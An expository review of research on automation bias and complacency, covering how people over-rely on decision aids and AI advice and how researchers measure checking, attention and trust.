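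### What the broad term gains and loses

Using one term for all overreliance lets reviewers bring together studies of ECGs, mammograms, prescriptions and chatbots. Most of these studies recorded what people decided but not what they looked at, and a stricter definition would exclude many of them. For a hospital choosing between two decision aids, knowing how often each one makes decisions worse is more useful than a precise account of the psychology.

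The psychology behind the errors matters once the hospital tries to reduce them. Alberdi and colleagues argued in 2009 that words like "over-reliance" can lead designers to the wrong remedy because they suggest a single cause. Suppose Dan, Esther and Farid each fail to recall a patient whose cancer the tool did not mark. Dan saw no mark and cut the search short. Esther found a faint shadow but decided that the tool would have marked anything serious. Farid spent so long dismissing false marks elsewhere on the image that there was no time left to search properly. Most of the studies above would count Farid's error as automation bias, although Farid did not rely on the tool.

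The hospital might respond by making readers record a provisional decision before they see any marks. This should help Dan, who could no longer treat the absence of marks as a reason to stop looking. It may do little for Esther, who could record "no recall" for a borderline shadow, expecting the tool to catch it if it matters. It adds another step to Farid's job, which already takes too long.

An overall rate of harm can also hide who is harmed. The original trial of the mammography tool found no significant effect on readers' average performance, but Alberdi and colleagues found that the tool had reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on others. They pointed out that an aid could make the average patient safer while putting patients of a particular age or ethnic group at greater risk.

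## Whether bias and complacency are distinct, and how to measure them

Someone who sensibly checks a reliable machine only now and then will still miss some of its failures. The psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to research on complacency in 2000, and Moray returned to it in 2003. A person with several displays can't watch them all at once, so they will miss some failures even if they divide their attention as well as possible. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the person looked less often than they should have.

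Moray and Inagaki also disliked the word "complacency". "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", they wrote, when the real fault may be poor design (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

Their objection applies to Parasuraman's 1993 experiment. People whose automation had constant reliability caught only a third of its failures, but nobody had worked out how often they should have looked at the meters while also tracking a target and pumping fuel.

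### How much checking is enough

One answer comes from the AutoCAMS experiments, which measured checking separately from its results. They compared the readings an operator opened with a normative model, a list of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, so an operator who opened only half of them had checked too little even if the aid was right.

But a complete check isn't always a worthwhile one. Suppose Grace uses software that reads invoices and enters the amounts in a company's accounts. Comparing an entry with the original invoice takes £1 of Grace's time, and a wrong entry costs £40 to sort out later. Checking pays only if:

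chance of an error × loss that the check prevents > cost of the check

If the software gets one invoice in 100 wrong, each check costs £1 and saves 40p on average, so Grace should leave the entries alone. Over 1,000 invoices, about ten mistakes will get through and cost £400, whereas checking everything would cost £1,000. Grace would score 0% against a standard of complete checking, and a manager who saw only the ten mistakes might call Grace complacent. Checking saves money once the software gets more than one invoice in 40 wrong. It also saves money on very large invoices, where a mistake might cost £4,000, even if only one in 1,000 is wrong.

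This calculation assumes that Grace knows the error rate. If an update makes the software much worse, someone who never checks won't find out until people complain, so a few spot checks are more useful than the formula implies. It also assumes that the person who does the checking bears the loss from a missed error. A nurse saves a minute by skipping a check, but the patient gets the wrong drug if the software made a mistake.

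In AutoCAMS, opening a reading took one click, and the researchers had warned the students that the aid could be wrong. Students who opened only half the readings therefore seem to have checked too little for their task. But a list of readings doesn't include how much effort a check takes or how much harm a wrong repair does, so it can't show how thoroughly an operator in a real control room should check.

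Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to account for these costs in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated, and used a cost function to score how efficiently people divided their attention. In their model, the automation's reliability did not change the best way to divide attention.

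Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. They found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a more "expensive" way but became more efficient over time. They argued that this didn't fit complacency, presumably because complacent people should get worse at monitoring as they grow used to the automation.

The model also doesn't support checking a reliable machine less, since the recommended amount of checking didn't change with reliability. In Grace's case, though, the error rate matters a great deal. The best amount of checking depends on the task and on which losses the modeller includes.

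The evidence is mixed on whether people adjust to how reliable automation is. Parasuraman's participants who used automation of constant reliability showed no sign of adjusting. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt et al., 2019) describes another study in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though even then they did worse than people working by hand.

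### Whether "complacency" explains anything

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety and human error, argued in 2004 that complacency is a "folk model", an everyday idea that sounds like an explanation but isn't one. They objected that it replaces one label with another. For example, calling a missed warning complacency doesn't explain why the crew missed it. They also objected that no result could prove the idea wrong and that people stretch it to situations it was never meant to cover.

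Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008. They mainly defended situation awareness (knowing what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation, three related ideas that had faced the same charge. They argued that researchers can measure these through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings, and that none of them is just another name for performance. Workload can be high even when performance is good, for example when a student finds an exam exhausting but still gets full marks.

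This defence works for complacency only if researchers measure attention as well as missed failures. Bahner and colleagues measured both, and their results could have gone against them, because the students who followed the wrong diagnosis might have checked as much as everyone else.

Something like this happened in a later AutoCAMS experiment, where most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had made a full check. Manzey and colleagues suspected that many of them had looked without taking in what they saw. On its own, this is the kind of defence Dekker and Hollnagel complained about, because a theory that explains errors by inattention whether or not the person looked can't be proved wrong. The recall test made it possible to check the suggestion, but only on a handful of students.

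Alberdi and colleagues argued in 2009 that what looks like complacency may often result from complex decision-making under uncertainty. They diagrammed how an alerting tool could lead someone to miss a problem. A person might search less, give the tool's marks more weight than its designers intended, or demand stronger evidence before acting on anything the tool hadn't marked.

Some of the routes involve no reliance on the tool, as with Farid, the mammogram reader who ran out of time after dismissing false marks. A more sensitive tool misses fewer cancers but usually marks more harmless areas, which can make this problem worse.

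Alberdi and colleagues also cite Wickens and Dixon, who argued that people often know an aid is unreliable but choose to depend on it anyway to save their attention for other tasks. Their argument is close to Moray's because it describes a trade-off rather than a state of contentment.

Splitting complacency into separate causes meets Dekker and Hollnagel's demand for something more specific. But Alberdi and colleagues called their three main routes conjectures, and researchers can't directly observe many of the causes in the diagram. "Complex decision-making" could become as vague a label as "complacency" if investigators used it without finding out which route a person took.

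### One phenomenon or two

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) treated bias and complacency as responses to different failures. Participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, so that they came to depend on it. The aid then unexpectedly gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice. A control group had no aid. The researchers took the effects of wrong advice as a sign of automation bias and the effects of missing advice as a sign of complacency.

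While the aid worked, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced people's workload. Wrong advice and missing advice both undermined these benefits. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, while people whose advice went missing took longer. Earlier comparisons had mixed up the type of failure with how much people expected it, but in this study both groups were facing their first failure.

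This result is a good reason for designers to worry more about wrong advice than about missing advice, and Wickens and colleagues recommended that aids show when they are less confident. It is weaker evidence that bias and complacency have different causes, because wrong advice supplies a wrong answer and so can do more damage even if people are equally inattentive in both cases.

The absence of advice may also be a poor test of complacency, because a person who expects a diagnosis can usually tell that none has come. Parasuraman's participants had no such clue, because a green "OK" light stayed on when the computer missed a malfunction.

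Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, instead divide automation bias into two kinds. It is "weak" when people follow a machine without consulting accessible evidence against it, and "strong" when they follow it despite having attended to that evidence. In the spacecraft example, Alice never opened the flow meter, so her bias was weak. Carol read the meter and followed the aid anyway, so hers was strong. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that weak bias overlaps with complacency. On this view, the important distinction is between weak and strong bias, and Alice has more in common with a complacent supervisor than with Carol.

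They draw the distinction partly for moral reasons. They consider weak bias a form of negligence, and they argue that in strong bias a person hands over a judgement that may be their own duty to make.

They also contrast two explanations of automation bias. One is that people use the machine as a mental shortcut to save effort. The other is that they trust it more than its performance warrants. Saving effort explains Alice's error well but not Carol's, because Carol had already done the work of checking. Excessive trust could explain either error.

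How much each cause matters may depend on how hard the contradicting data are to get. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's earlier work found that believing computers are superior strongly predicted compliance when the data were easy to see. Skitka thought that attention and effort mattered more when the data were harder to get. This makes sense, since people save little effort by ignoring a number already in front of them.

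The division doesn't clearly cover Ben's case, in which Ben opened the meter but didn't take in the number. Ben tried to verify the diagnosis, so the bias isn't weak as they define it, but never registered the contradiction, so it isn't strong either. Real experiments can also include more than one kind of case. Jovchevski and colleagues use the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues as their example of weak bias, because students with an aid looked up less information. Yet nearly half of those who opened the page contradicting a false alarm still followed the alarm.

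Their example of strong bias is a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images with and without AI advice. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts adopted advice that contradicted their own assessment. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. Time pressure made the harmful changes more damaging but not more common.

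Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, whatever the person's confidence. The experts' deference to the AI could therefore be excessive even if they deferred because they felt unsure. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy and then accepts an AI's high-risk rating. Deferring is unreasonable here, despite the officer's lack of confidence, because the officer knows that the AI's data underrepresent people with that kind of income.

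The reply works for the loan officer, who had a specific reason to doubt the AI, but less well for the pathologists. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 harmful changes as the cases of excessive trust, but deferring to the AI can be reasonable even if it sometimes does harm. The fair test is whether deferring did more harm than good over all 67 cases, and a split of 38 harmful changes to 29 helpful ones could easily be due to chance.

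An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) provides better evidence. Participants saw a stranger's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate with that stranger. Among those who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated anyway in the control group, compared with 44% of those whom an AI advised to cooperate. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Many participants therefore acted against a firm view they had formed from the evidence because of the AI. They may have had some reason to think that the AI knew more than they did, so the result shows deference more clearly than it shows bias.

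### What each measure can detect

The measures that researchers use differ in how well they can tell Alice, Ben and Carol apart.

| Measure | Alice, who didn't look | Ben, who looked without seeing | Carol, who discounted the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Wrong repair | Wrong repair | Wrong repair |
| Information opened | Meter not opened | Meter opened | Meter opened |
| Eye movements | No look at the meter | Perhaps a brief look | Perhaps a longer look |
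| Recall test | No reading to report | Reading forgotten or wrong | Low reading reported |
| Trust questionnaire | High or low | High or low | High or low |

Error counts are the easiest data to collect and matter most to anyone harmed by the errors, but they don't measure attention. Counting how often people agree with an aid is a worse measure. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), people agreed with an automated aid 87% of the time, and the aid was right 87% of the time. They could have got this result by following the aid blindly or by judging well for themselves. When the aid was wrong, they agreed with it 71% of the time. They weren't following it completely blindly, but the 71% includes people who would have made the same mistake without the aid.

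Counting negative consultations deals with part of this problem, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, treats it as a more precise measure of automation bias. But the count can't show whether someone who changed a correct answer overlooked the contradicting evidence or discounted it.

Researchers can identify people who never looked at a reading by recording which readings they open. This method requires a display that hides each reading until someone asks for it, as AutoCAMS does. Most cockpits and control rooms show many readings at once, and people may glance at a dial more readily than they would click to reveal it. The number of clicks may therefore underestimate how much people would check in an ordinary workplace.

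Eye tracking avoids this problem because it works with ordinary displays. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) described an experiment in which people operated a simulated robotic arm by hand, with a guiding line on the screen, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After hours of practice and six trials without a fault, wrong coordinates directed the arm into a table. More automation improved performance on the routine trials but worsened it when the coordinates were wrong. Wickens attributed this decline partly to people looking less at a process when automation does more of the work.

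Wickens also used a model of where people look, based on how noticeable a display is, how much effort it takes to look there, how likely something is to happen there and how important the task is. Wickens reported that a model of complacency accurately predicted how much performance would suffer in the robotic-arm experiment. But Grace also had to weigh effort, likelihood and importance when deciding whether to check an invoice. Eye tracking can show that people look at reliable automation less without showing that they look too little. It also can't show what they took in, as with the pilots who looked at their flight computer's mode and still got it wrong.

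Recall tests come closest to separating Ben from Carol, but memory can change after the decision. The tests also interrupt the task, and once a researcher has asked what the meter showed, participants will probably watch it more carefully. This makes it hard to test the same person repeatedly.

Questionnaires measure attitudes that might make someone prone to complacency. The best known, the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, has 20 statements that people rate from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". One is that using a cash machine is faster than going to a bank teller, which many people might agree with simply because it is true.

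*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes a 2001 study by Prinzel and colleagues that compared students' scores on this scale with their performance. The 40 students monitored an automated system while doing a tracking task and managing fuel by hand. Those with high scores were worse at monitoring, but they were also worse at tracking, which wasn't automated. Scores on the scale correlated strongly with a questionnaire about everyday mental lapses, such as failing to notice signposts (0.71), and with proneness to boredom (0.60). High scores may therefore reflect a general tendency to be distracted rather than complacency about machines.

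Trust ratings don't consistently predict behaviour. Alberdi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's trust in a tool strongly predicted how often they used it. But in a 2026 report from USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, neither aviators' general trust in automation nor their trust in the particular system predicted their use of it. A higher workload did make them comply more. Even if trust reliably predicted use, that wouldn't show that it predicts missed failures, because someone can use an aid constantly and check it every time.

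Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed an AI's correct advice and rejected its wrong advice. They concluded that trust ratings don't show whether people can do this, and that researchers have not agreed on a measure that does. A person who accepts everything from a highly accurate AI will make mostly correct decisions even if they can't tell good advice from bad.
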